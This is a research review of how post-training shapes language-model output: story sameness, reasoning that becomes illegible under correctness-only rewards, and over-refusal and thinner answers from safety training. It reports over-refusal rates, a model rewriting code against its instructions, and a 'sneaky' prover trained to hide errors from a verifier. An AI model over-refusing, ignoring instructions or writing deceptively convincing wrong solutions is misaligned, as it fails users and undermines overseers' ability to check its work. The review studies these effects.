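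The lighthouses in the models' stories seem to support the opposite conclusion. "Elias" occurs about two to four times per million words in the text used to train the Olmo 3 base model, about 53 times per million in the fiction used for post-training, and 2,428 times per million in the stories that the four models wrote. The share of post-training stories containing any of the 11 common words also rises with each stage, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

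This suggests that a few thousand stories, used at the right stage, can have a large influence. But Hamilton and Mimno didn't test this by retraining a model without those stories. Fortier and colleagues also found that how often an image appears in the base model's training text doesn't predict whether the model tends to produce it, so a base model could have a latent tendency to write about lighthouses even though they are rare in its data.

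### The case that alignment isn't to blame

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) rejects the idea that alignment training creates the "AI voice". He counted 24 surface features, including semicolons, headers and "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models, and compared the rates with those in large samples of human text. Four of the base models had instruction-tuned counterparts in the study, and the two models in each pair did not differ significantly in how far they were from the human rates (all p > 0.25).

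Mahapatra thinks this is because the human samples contain all kinds of writing, while people mostly ask chatbots for formal explanations. His 15 prompts also asked for formal explanations, such as an analysis of remote work. Anyone answering them would use more headers and fewer of the devices found in novels. A model that has started a numbered list also tends to continue it. He acknowledges that he hasn't tested this mechanism directly.

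The statistical argument is weak. A high p-value only means that the test didn't detect a difference, and the measured differences were often large. From the base model to its tuned version, the average feature rate relative to human text changed by −14%, +138%, +174% and +1,194%. In the last case, headers alone account for more than four fifths of the tuned model's average, because they almost never occur in the human sample. When one of the 24 features can dominate the average this much, the test is unlikely to detect a difference.

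The studies also held different things fixed. Mahapatra gave both models in a pair the same essay prompts and compared each with human writing in general. In the detector study by Anand and colleagues, the base model, the tuned model and the human author all continued the same opening. The gap was still large, both with Pangram and with a second detector, GPTZero, which flagged 84.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 2.9% of the base models'. Anand and colleagues also measured how long a run of words each text shared with a huge collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing tested, the shared runs were longest in human continuations, shorter in base models' and shortest in tuned models'.

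Context probably explains part of the difference between a chatbot's answers and human writing in general, as Mahapatra says. But it can't explain a gap between two models that continue the same text. His results also don't contradict the findings about variety, because he measured average rates, not how much answers differ from each other. A model could use semicolons at the same rate before and after training even if training made it set every story in a lighthouse.

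### When sameness is a loss

Someone with a factual question loses nothing if the model gives everyone else the same correct answer. Much of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in variety among all 16 answers with the fall among only the correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the fall remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on one coding test, so nearly all the variety lost on that coding test was in errors.

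Sameness can still mislead people who ask a question twice to check the answer, because the model may repeat the same misconception. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than relying on a single answer.

On questions with many good answers, a model's answers can become more alike without losing much useful content. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on controversial questions and requests for advice, and found that the chat model gathered into one answer what the base model spread over several. On the controversial questions, the overlap in vocabulary between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. But the chat model's answers were about 11 times as long, and they more often presented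 both sides where the base model had said yes or no. GPT-4 classified most of what the chat model left out as unhelpful.

This benefits a reader who asks once, but that reader has to get through a much longer answer. It also doesn't explain every case. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same questions were less than a quarter as long as the Llama chat model's, yet they overlapped even more, at 0.45. Lake and colleagues also relied on GPT-4 to decide what was helpful.

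On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, the Think line lost 78% of its variety. That may be an improvement if every user now gets a fair account of the disagreement rather than one side at random, but it is a serious loss if every user gets the same side. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't show which perspectives disappeared, so contested questions need a closer look than a diversity score allows.

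The loss is clearest in stories, because one story can't contain all the others the model might have told. The finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of story comparisons, according to a model judge, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The finished model is better for a reader who wants one story, but a parent who asks for a new one every night may get repeated elements. If each story has a 51% chance of including a lighthouse, the chance of at least two stories with lighthouses in a week is about 95%. More detailed requests might help, but Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behavior with more complex prompts.

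Daily users may also tire of a manner they liked at first, which a test with one answer per reader would miss. Sometimes the sameness bothers someone other than the user. Students who use language models for their assignments may each be quite happy with the result, but their teachers read many of these texts. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes how a single text can seem compelling and original to these teachers, but reading many from the same prompt can be deflating.

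## Clarity: what happens when only correct answers are rewarded

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only slightly reduced the variety of Olmo 3's outputs when researchers applied it directly to the base model. But critics of coding rewards mostly complain that the resulting models' writing is hard to read.

1. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.
2. Many texts lead to the same correct answer, and some are much more readable than others.
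3. So training has no reason to keep the readable ones.

The first premise holds for the mathematics checker in Olmo 3's training, and the second is obvious to anyone who has marked homework. But together they imply only that nothing protects readability, not that readability will fall.

### Why the argument predicts drift

In the amplification formula, training multiplies the starting probability of each text by $e^{r/\beta}$. A correctness reward is 1 for every correct solution, so for a readable correct solution $y_1$ and an unreadable correct one $y_2$,

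$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)\,e^{1/\beta}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)\,e^{1/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}.$$

If a readable and an unreadable solution are both correct, they get the same reward, so training doesn't change their relative likelihood. If the readable one was four times as likely before training, it still is afterwards. This result depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which some researchers leave out. Without the penalty, a model that always writes the unreadable solution gets the same reward as one that always writes the readable one, and chance may largely determine which one training produces.

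Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved a general version of this. They define a model's language drift as its average divergence from human writing,

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big],$$

counting both the reasoning and the answer. Training that never lowers the rate of correct answers can still produce any amount of drift. SFT has an upper limit, because the model has to stay close to its examples. Sullivan and Koller are careful to add that RLVR permits drift without necessarily causing it. They expect drift when a task is new to the model, so that it has to discover new behavior, and little drift when training only brings out something the model could already do.

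Sullivan and Koller tested this by training three small base models on school mathematics with either SFT or RLVR, using five random seeds each. Other small models then read part of each solution, without the question, and predicted its final answer. Llama and Gemma could barely solve the problems before training, and their solutions were easier to follow after SFT than after RLVR, even at similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and there was virtually no difference between its SFT and RLVR solutions in how easy they were to follow. Sullivan and Koller expected this pattern, but they tested only three models, and no people read the solutions. They also compared RLVR with SFT, so the gap could mean that imitating worked solutions made the models clearer rather than that RLVR made them less clear.

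Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, compared models before and after RLVR on 40 reasoning tasks. They deleted the answer from a model's reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini infer it twice, once with the question and once without. If the two guesses matched, they counted the reasoning as sufficient on its own. For their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks, which looks more like drift than a general decline. Tasks with clear reasoning before training also tended to have clear reasoning afterwards, with a correlation of 0.62.

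Drift makes writing worse only if something biases it in that direction, and the model's starting point may be enough. A model that starts close to human writing has many more ways to become garbled than to become clearer, so even undirected changes will probably make its writing less clear.

A second possible pressure is that unreadable text may lead to correct answers more often. Suppose a model writes neat solutions 80% of the time and gets half of them right, and writes messy ones, which try the problem in several ways, 20% of the time and gets 90% of those right. With a very weak drift penalty, the formula leaves only the correct solutions, and the messy share rises to

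$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 31\%.$$

There is some evidence for this kind of pressure. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found that removing the illegible parts of frontier models' reasoning made the models perform considerably worse. They also note that when DeepSeek penalized its R1 model for mixing languages in its reasoning, readability improved but performance fell.

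Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward, which they take to mean that developers must accept more drift to keep advancing. But the theorem doesn't show that more accurate models must be less readable, because the drift can come entirely from the answers, as they acknowledge. Their idealized human writing includes every possible wrong answer with some probability, so a model that is never wrong is infinitely far from it, even if its prose is ordinary.

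### The prover-verifier experiment

The best evidence that rewarding only correctness can make text harder for people to follow comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which studied legibility, meaning how easily a reader can follow a solution and check that it is right. The researchers started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had light training on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. They then trained it on school mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers.

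The model became much more accurate. Its solutions also became longer, because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 people judge whether solutions were valid (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, OpenAI, 2024). The judges had 45 seconds per solution and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. Half of the solutions they saw from each version of the model were correct. After excluding four judges who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments. The judges made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones, and they took longer to reach correct judgments. The loss was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve,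 where checking matters most.

This comparison is unusually informative because it used human readers and tested one model before and after a single kind of training. However, judges had only 45 seconds, so it is hard to tell whether they failed because the prose was strange or because there was too much of it. Both count as a loss of clarity, but they would need different fixes. Solving a problem several ways probably also helps the model get it right, so this may be a case of the second pressure, in which a habit that hurts readers earns more reward.

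Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions readable by training the model, which they called the prover, against a much smaller model, called the verifier, that stood in for a human reader. The verifier's training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Each round of training had two phases.

In the first phase, the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and from provers in earlier rounds. In the second phase, the prompt gave the prover one of two roles. A "helpful" prover was supposed to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and a "sneaky" one with incorrect solutions. The next verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions, so tricks that had worked before tended to stop working.

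The reward depended on $v$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the other attempts at the same problem in that batch. In the helpful role, a correct solution with a positive $v$ received $v$ and an incorrect one received $-v$. In the sneaky role, the signs were reversed. Any solution with a $v$ of zero or less received $-1$, whether or not it was correct. A correct but unconvincing solution could therefore receive less than a slightly convincing wrong one, which may partly explain why the method reduced accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well, and they didn't test the results on people.

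OpenAI's examples show how the sneaky prover improved. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly and then wrote that five times nine is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, and every later step followed correctly from that mistake. Human judges also found it harder to spot the errors in later rounds, but this was a pilot with only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order and may have been getting tired.

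In the main human test, the helpful prover's solutions became easier to check over the rounds, as judges got faster and more accurate. By the end, the solutions were as legible as the starting model's and much more often correct. No human had rated legibility during training. But the prover achieved only half the accuracy gain that came from rewarding correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

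The method also depended on choosing a suitable verifier. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable, and the prover produced padding such as "Let us explain about some useful concepts" followed by nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Training a model to write for an equally capable model apparently doesn't make its text clear to people.

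### Separating solving from explaining

The legibility tax may arise partly because the model has to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. A student can work in rough notes and then write out a neat proof, but Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover to use one text for both. They suggested training a second model to turn the prover's working into an explanation.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original legibility tax at about 20 points, with 60% accuracy for the legible prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee instead trained a solver only for correctness, then had a translator rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer even if it was wrong, in which case the reward also discouraged the translator from making it especially convincing.

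The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translator 56.9%, so separating the jobs barely reduced accuracy. A prover that Kim and Lee trained by a method similar to the original got only 22.3%. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the jobs, since this prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have hurt its accuracy.

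The study included no experiments with human readers. It reports that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but the sample outputs are the only evidence that people would find them clearer. Matching the solver's answer 99.8% of the time doesn't show that an explanation is readable, because a translator could copy the answer and put almost anything above it. The study shows that the loss of accuracy can be avoided, but not whether the explanations stay legible when it is.

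The distinction matters for chat assistants because many of them reason first and then write a separate answer, and evidence about the reasoning doesn't automatically apply to the answer. Sullivan and Koller give examples of strange language in both. A passage of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an independent evaluator, includes the line "Ear illusions", and the rest of the passage is no clearer. A sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models reads "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", where "Only owners can merge" would do. The first is a serious problem for anyone monitoring the model's reasoning, but the second is closer to what ordinary users complain about.

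### Conversation after training on mathematics

If rewarding correctness harms answers in general, a model trained only on mathematics should get worse at conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests this. Most comparisons of RLVR with preference training change the prompts and the reward together. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, with the same optimizer and the same number of prompts (5,000) in each run.

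The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions with known answers (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference or from a reward model that scored the whole response. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The two conversation scores are win rates against versions of GPT-4, as judged by a language model. The AlpacaEval score is adjusted for length.

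| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Median AlpacaEval answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% | 668 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% | 434–440 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% | 400 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% | 434–440 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% | 528 |
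| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% | 729 |

Training with a verifier made the model much better at conversation, but training on chat with a reward model improved it much more. Part of the verifier's benefit may have come from the model learning to end its answers. A quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit, compared with 3% after training on mathematics with a verifier.

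Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is a better test of whether RLVR does damage because it was already an assistant. Its chat scores changed little when it was trained with a verifier. Training on mathematics moved its AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%, while training on web questions gave 23.0% and 25.0%. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised the scores to 35.1% and 45.9%.

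The prompts also explain much of the difference that people might attribute to the reward. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics prompts for the Qwen model but replaced the verifier with a reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose by only 4.4 points. With the web questions as prompts, where good answers can differ in more ways, the same change added 12.7 points. Competition problems presumably give a model little practice in the kinds of writing that chat needs, whatever the reward.

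Length explains little of the gap. The model trained on chat wrote longer answers, but its Arena-Hard score fell only from 79.4% to 77.0% when Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting. The same adjustment lowered the score of the model trained on mathematics with a verifier from 64.2% to 62.8%. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in the same order but with smaller gaps.

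These preferences still come from models, and the winning model was trained to score highly on another model of human preference. The scores don't measure which answers people would understand better.

Training on checkable answers can do much more damage than this. *Vero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning about images. Without open-ended prompts in training, the model's score for captioning and following instructions fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because it gave terse answers to everything. When training included open-ended prompts, with a model judge to reward the answers, the score rose to 70.6 instead. The terse answers were clearly less useful, though terseness is nearly the opposite fault from long, mannered prose. The drop also shows that a model can carry a habit from tasks where short answers are enough to tasks that need longer ones.

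### Adding a reward for human-like answers

A direct way to test the argument is to supply the reason for readable text that a correctness reward lacks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, did this with a second model, a discriminator, which learned to tell human answers from the trained model's. The reward was

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times D,$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the answer. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. Among correct answers, the more human-like ones earn more.

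One task was fixing bugs in Python programs. People usually fix a bug by changing as little as possible, which makes the change easier for another programmer to review. The model trained only on passing tests learned to rewrite programs from scratch, against the instructions in its prompt. The model trained with the discriminator made small edits like those of human programmers. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, matching that of the model trained only on passing tests.

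This result helps explain the rewriting because the two models started from the same checkpoint and had to pass the same tests. If passing the tests had required large rewrites, a reward for small edits should have reduced accuracy. It didn't, so large rewrites weren't necessary for correct code, and the model kept making them because the reward didn't discourage them. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they added a reward for reasoning that was sufficient and that the model relied on. Both properties improved, and accuracy matched that of ordinary RLVR.

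A successful remedy doesn't always reveal the cause, though, since a human editor could improve a model's prose whatever had made it unclear. To show that the correctness reward made the text less clear, researchers also need to show that it was clearer before training, as Kirchner and colleagues did for mathematics. And an extra reward that restores readability without reducing accuracy in one task may reduce it in another, as the legibility tax and DeepSeek's language penalty suggest.

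Damani and colleagues' other writing experiment suggests a different cause, a preference reward. They trained a model to write stories, with no code or mathematics involved, and rewarded it when a model judge preferred its stories to human ones. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. Multiplying the reward by the discriminator's score brought the stories closer to human ones and lowered the win rate only slightly. A stronger drift penalty was less effective, perhaps because it compares models word by word, while tone is a property of the whole story.

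*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports a similar problem with a learned reward for expert-like writing. Training on that reward distorted sentence length, paragraphing and semicolon use. Adding simple rewards for those features moved them back toward human levels without lowering scores on the original reward. Even a reward designed to improve prose can therefore distort the features it leaves out.

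### From checked answers to prose

None of these studies trained a model on code and then tested whether people found its explanations harder to understand, so none directly tests the claim about coding rewards. The human evidence concerns solutions to school mathematics problems. The bug-fixing study measured the size of edits, which matters to programmers but doesn't show how clearly a model writes prose.

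The argument's first premise also holds for only part of the training that developers actually do. Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example, received rewards from a model judge on chat prompts. If commercial developers do the same, coding rewards can make ordinary answers worse only if habits learned on coding tasks spread to other tasks. This is possible, since mentions of goblins spread from one ChatGPT personality to the rest of ChatGPT in this way.

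Yin and colleagues ran a small test of such spreading. They took the model trained on chat with a reward model and trained it further on mathematics with a verifier. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 79.4% to 80.2%. When the second stage used web questions instead, both scores fell by less than a point. Training on mathematics might have caused the nine-point drop, but the AlpacaEval score was unstable. It had risen by 16 points in the last third of the original chat training.

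So rewarding models for coding could plausibly make their prose worse, especially if training is long and little of it rewards good writing. But the evidence doesn't show that the problem is structural, as Friedman describes it. Researchers have repeatedly improved the neglected qualities by adding a reward for them, sometimes without losing any accuracy. This fits better with Altman's explanation that OpenAI had neglected writing while it worked on other things.

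## Helpfulness: what safety training costs on harmless questions

Safety training is a form of alignment training, unlike training on code and mathematics. It teaches a model to hold back when an answer could do harm, but the model may also learn to hold back when there is no danger.

A model can fail to help with a harmless question by refusing it, or by answering it and leaving out what the reader needed. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. One model declines to give medical advice. Another replies that medicines can interact and that a pharmacist could help. A third replies that most adults can take both, and warns against taking anything else that contains paracetamol. Only the third reply is much help, but a researcher who counted refusals would score the second and third the same.

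### Refusals

Refusing a harmless question is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but contains alarming words.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why safety training can make models refuse harmless requests. The training often pairs harmful requests with refusals, but most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. One of the paper's examples asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. A model that learns to refuse this may also learn to refuse harmless requests about making videos, or even requests that begin "Can you help me".

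To test this, they had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request and gave the cleaned-up versions to an "uncensored" Llama 3 model. The model refused 3.6% of them before safety training and 71% afterwards, although the training had also included helpful answers to ordinary requests. When GPT-4o made the requests vaguer and less like the originals, the trained model refused 45%. So refusals seem to depend heavily on how similar a request is to the harmful examples.

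Later training stages can add to the refusals. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. On 29 sensitive questions, such as those about domestic violence and the acceptance of gay people, OLMo 32B refused 9.3% of the time after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The answers it still gave moved closer to what people had told pollsters, rising from 0.60 to 0.67 on a 0-to-1 scale of closeness at the DPO stage and then staying there. The 35.7% comes from prompts that told the model to imagine being a particular nationality, which some people might want a model to decline.

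The newest models rarely refuse harmless questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of its harmless test prompts through the API and 0.34% on the Claude website, where a system prompt applies. The prompts covered 16 sensitive policy areas in seven languages. But this test counts only prompts the model declined to engage with, so the vague answer about the pharmacist would pass.

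Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions and on safeguards outside the model. The previous version, Claude Fable 5, refused 0.01% of the same kind of prompts through the API. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, found it refusing nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In another company's tests, an older Claude model took over on about 8% of tasks. This appears to result from product safeguards, in which case it shows little about how training changed the model.

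Ordinary benchmarks are no better at detecting answers that leave things out, because their questions, such as school mathematics problems, rarely look dangerous enough to prompt cautious answers. To detect these omissions, researchers need to ask harmless questions that look risky and compare the answers with another model's.

### Comparing whole answers

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared each of four released models with an unaligned copy that lacked its safety behavior. The prompts were harmless but risky-looking questions, 100 each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. Translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai brought the total to 1,800 prompts in six languages. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, on a five-point scale from a clear win for one model to a clear win for the other.

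The rate at which the judge preferred the unaligned answer is what Yoon and colleagues call the Safety Cost. For a language $L$,

$$\mathrm{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L).$$

They conclude that safety training consistently reduces helpfulness on harmless questions more for people who use other languages than for English speakers. The table shows this reduction averaged over the three collections.

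| Model | English | Average of the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, without its reasoning mode | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The pattern is clear for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the opposite pattern, so "consistently" is too strong. Yoon and colleagues explain the Qwen3 result by arguing that its safety training doesn't take effect outside English and so reduces helpfulness less there. Their own figures give little support to this explanation. On a test of harmful prompts, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers 6.7% of the time in both English and Thai, and between 3.5% and 10.2% of the time in the other four languages.

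Their more important finding for communication is that much of the drop in helpfulness doesn't come from refusals. The drop closely followed the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, where the questions look most dangerous, but not on the other two collections. For example, Gemma's drop on OR-Bench was 7.5% in English and 33.0% in Korean, a gap of 25.5 points. It refused 1% of those questions in English and 6% in Korean, so the extra refusals can explain at most about 5 of the 25.5 points.

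Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasons the judge gave for its choices in the pairs where both models had answered. Informativeness, meaning practical detail and breadth of coverage, came first, followed by accuracy and clarity.

I'd expect this order from the judge's instructions alone.

Yoon and colleagues told the judge to consider how informative and useful each answer was and to ignore writing style, so its judgments provide little evidence about whether safety training made answers harder to read. The labels also seem to cover wins by either side, so some may describe what was good about the aligned answers.

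The paper's example of a loss without a refusal is a question about how to test security cameras. The aligned version of Qwen2.5 listed 10 checks. The unaligned copy listed 14, including alarm systems and keeping a record of the results, and the judge slightly preferred the longer list. Someone with only one camera might prefer the shorter list, and two answers from the same model could easily differ by this much.

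### Checks on length and on the judge

A judge that seems to prefer detailed answers may simply prefer longer ones, so Yoon and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs in which neither answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This kept 66% of the pairs. The gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 points to 13.3 for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5, so length accounts for roughly 30% of the gap. Some of that 30% may be a real loss of helpfulness, since a model that leaves things out will usually write less.

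More troubling, Gemma's unaligned copy typically gave answers 29% shorter than the aligned model's in English, while in the other languages the two models' answers were about the same length. Perhaps removing the safety behavior happened to make the copy terse in English. If so, English speakers' apparent advantage comes partly from comparing the aligned model with a weaker copy, not from gentler safety training.

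The judge agreed fairly well with people. Three volunteers, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, compared about 100 pairs each in their own language. Their verdicts matched the judge's about 77% of the time, counting ties. When the volunteer and the judge both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time. Because each language had only one volunteer, the comparison doesn't measure how often people would agree with each other.

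Yoon and colleagues also ran the comparison on 300 everyday instructions unrelated to safety. On these, the gap between English and the other languages was 6.2 points instead of 19.3 for Gemma, and about zero instead of 10.9 for Qwen2.5, so a test using only everyday instructions would have missed most of it.

### The matched checkpoints

Removing the safety behavior from a finished model doesn't recreate the model that would have existed without safety training. Yoon and colleagues therefore also used a stronger design, training two matched checkpoints. Both started from Qwen3-8B-Base and learned from the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One also got 20,000 more ordinary instructions from the same sources, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples based on the Olmo 3 recipe.

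| Safety Cost | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Thai | Average outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched checkpoints, 8B | 57.9% | 41.5% | 43.8% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 41.6% |
| Released Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 55.6% | 47.0% | 44.1% | 45.0% | 47.9% |

They left out Korean because the small models wrote garbled Korean.

This reverses the main pattern, because helpfulness falls most for English speakers, but it matches the released model from the same family. Yoon and colleagues take the match as evidence that their way of producing unaligned copies didn't create the differences between languages. That is somewhat reassuring about Qwen3, but all the safety examples were in English, which might be enough to concentrate the loss there whatever happened in the released model. And the main pattern comes from Gemma and Qwen2.5, which have no matched checkpoints. Yoon and colleagues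 say they had the resources to train only one family.

### When is a preference a loss?

If the judge preferred the unaligned model's answer in 41.6% of pairs, whether safety training made the answers worse on balance depends on how many pairs were ties. With 30% ties, the aligned model won only 28.4% of pairs, so training made the answers worse. With 10% ties, it won 48.4%, so training made them better. The two models win equally often when 16.8% of pairs are ties.

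In the comparison with human volunteers, the volunteer or the judge called a tie in 94 of the 292 pairs (32%).

In the main study, Yoon and colleagues treat the aligned model's win rate as 100% minus the cost, so ties are already split between the two sides and a cost below 50% means the aligned model came out ahead. If they scored the matched checkpoints the same way, the safety-trained model won by 58.4% to 41.6% outside English and lost only in English, by 57.9% to 42.1%.

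Among the released models, Gemma's aligned version beat its unaligned copy by 82.5% to 17.5% in English and by 63.2% to 36.8% in other languages. So Gemma's alignment still helped non-English speakers, but less than it helped English speakers. Llama's two versions were about even, and Qwen3's aligned version lost to its unaligned copy in English and Chinese.

The unaligned copies had lost some general ability, so the comparison doesn't establish that safety training made Gemma more helpful. On a set of multilingual benchmarks, Gemma's unaligned copy averaged 62.2 compared with 66.0 for the original, and Qwen3's averaged 65.5 compared with 69.2. This loss could make the originals look more helpful by comparison, so safety training could have reduced helpfulness more than the comparison suggests. The study gives fair evidence that the result varies by language for two models, but it can't show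 how much safety training reduced helpfulness in any of the four.

The matched checkpoints avoid that problem, but the safety-trained one saw a quarter fewer ordinary instructions because 20,000 safety examples replaced them. That could explain why it lost in English, but so could the safety examples themselves. It apparently won in other languages despite the same disadvantage, so something else must have helped it. For instance, if the safety examples had fuller answers than the ones they replaced, the model may have learned to write fuller answers to all requests. A third checkpoint, trained on all 80,000 ordinary instructions plus the safety examples, would help separate these effects.

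The English result is still the study's best evidence of a real loss. With 300 prompts, 57.9% is nearly three standard errors above an even split, though the standard error accounts only for the choice of prompts, not differences between training runs. Yoon and colleagues don't separate the loss caused by refusals from the loss caused by less substantial answers.

### Training models to refuse less

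Most attempts to reduce this loss of helpfulness target refusals. Xue and colleagues' explanation suggests training the model to answer the cleaned-up versions of the harmful requests. They kept the harmful requests and refusals in the training data the same and added either 248 such examples or about 22,000 general instructions. The Llama 3 model refused 96% of school mathematics problems when trained with the general instructions, but only 1% with the 248 matched examples. On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%.

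The model became slightly less safe, failing to refuse 8% of harmful requests on one test, compared with 1.4%. The recipe was also much cruder than a commercial one, since no company would release an assistant that refused 96% of school mathematics questions. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so an evasive answer without those phrases would have counted as a success.

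Each training example pushes a model's weights in some direction. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that the pushes from harmful requests mostly share a few directions. Its method, GOAL, removes those directions from the pushes of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that learning to answer the harmless requests interferes less with learning to refuse the harmful ones. GOAL also trains the model to represent the two kinds of request differently.

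With 500 training examples, GOAL raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard questions that Llama 2 13B answered from 20% to 73%, while its safety scores stayed about the same. Ordinary fine-tuning, with look-alike questions chosen the same way, reached 59%, so most of the improvement came from including good examples. Across three models, scores on general tests fell by at most 0.7 points. Contrastive refinement, proposed in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, reached 62% in the same comparison but lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.2 points.

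Chen and colleagues mainly measured whether the model complied, not how good its answer was. A method could therefore score very well by turning refusals into vague answers.

### Safe completions

OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025 to try to improve the answers themselves. Under the older approach, the model learned to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this could work. OpenAI's o3 gave a full answer when asked for the electrical details of igniting a firework composition from a distance, but replied only that it couldn't help when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

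Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of the request. A reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \times s.$$

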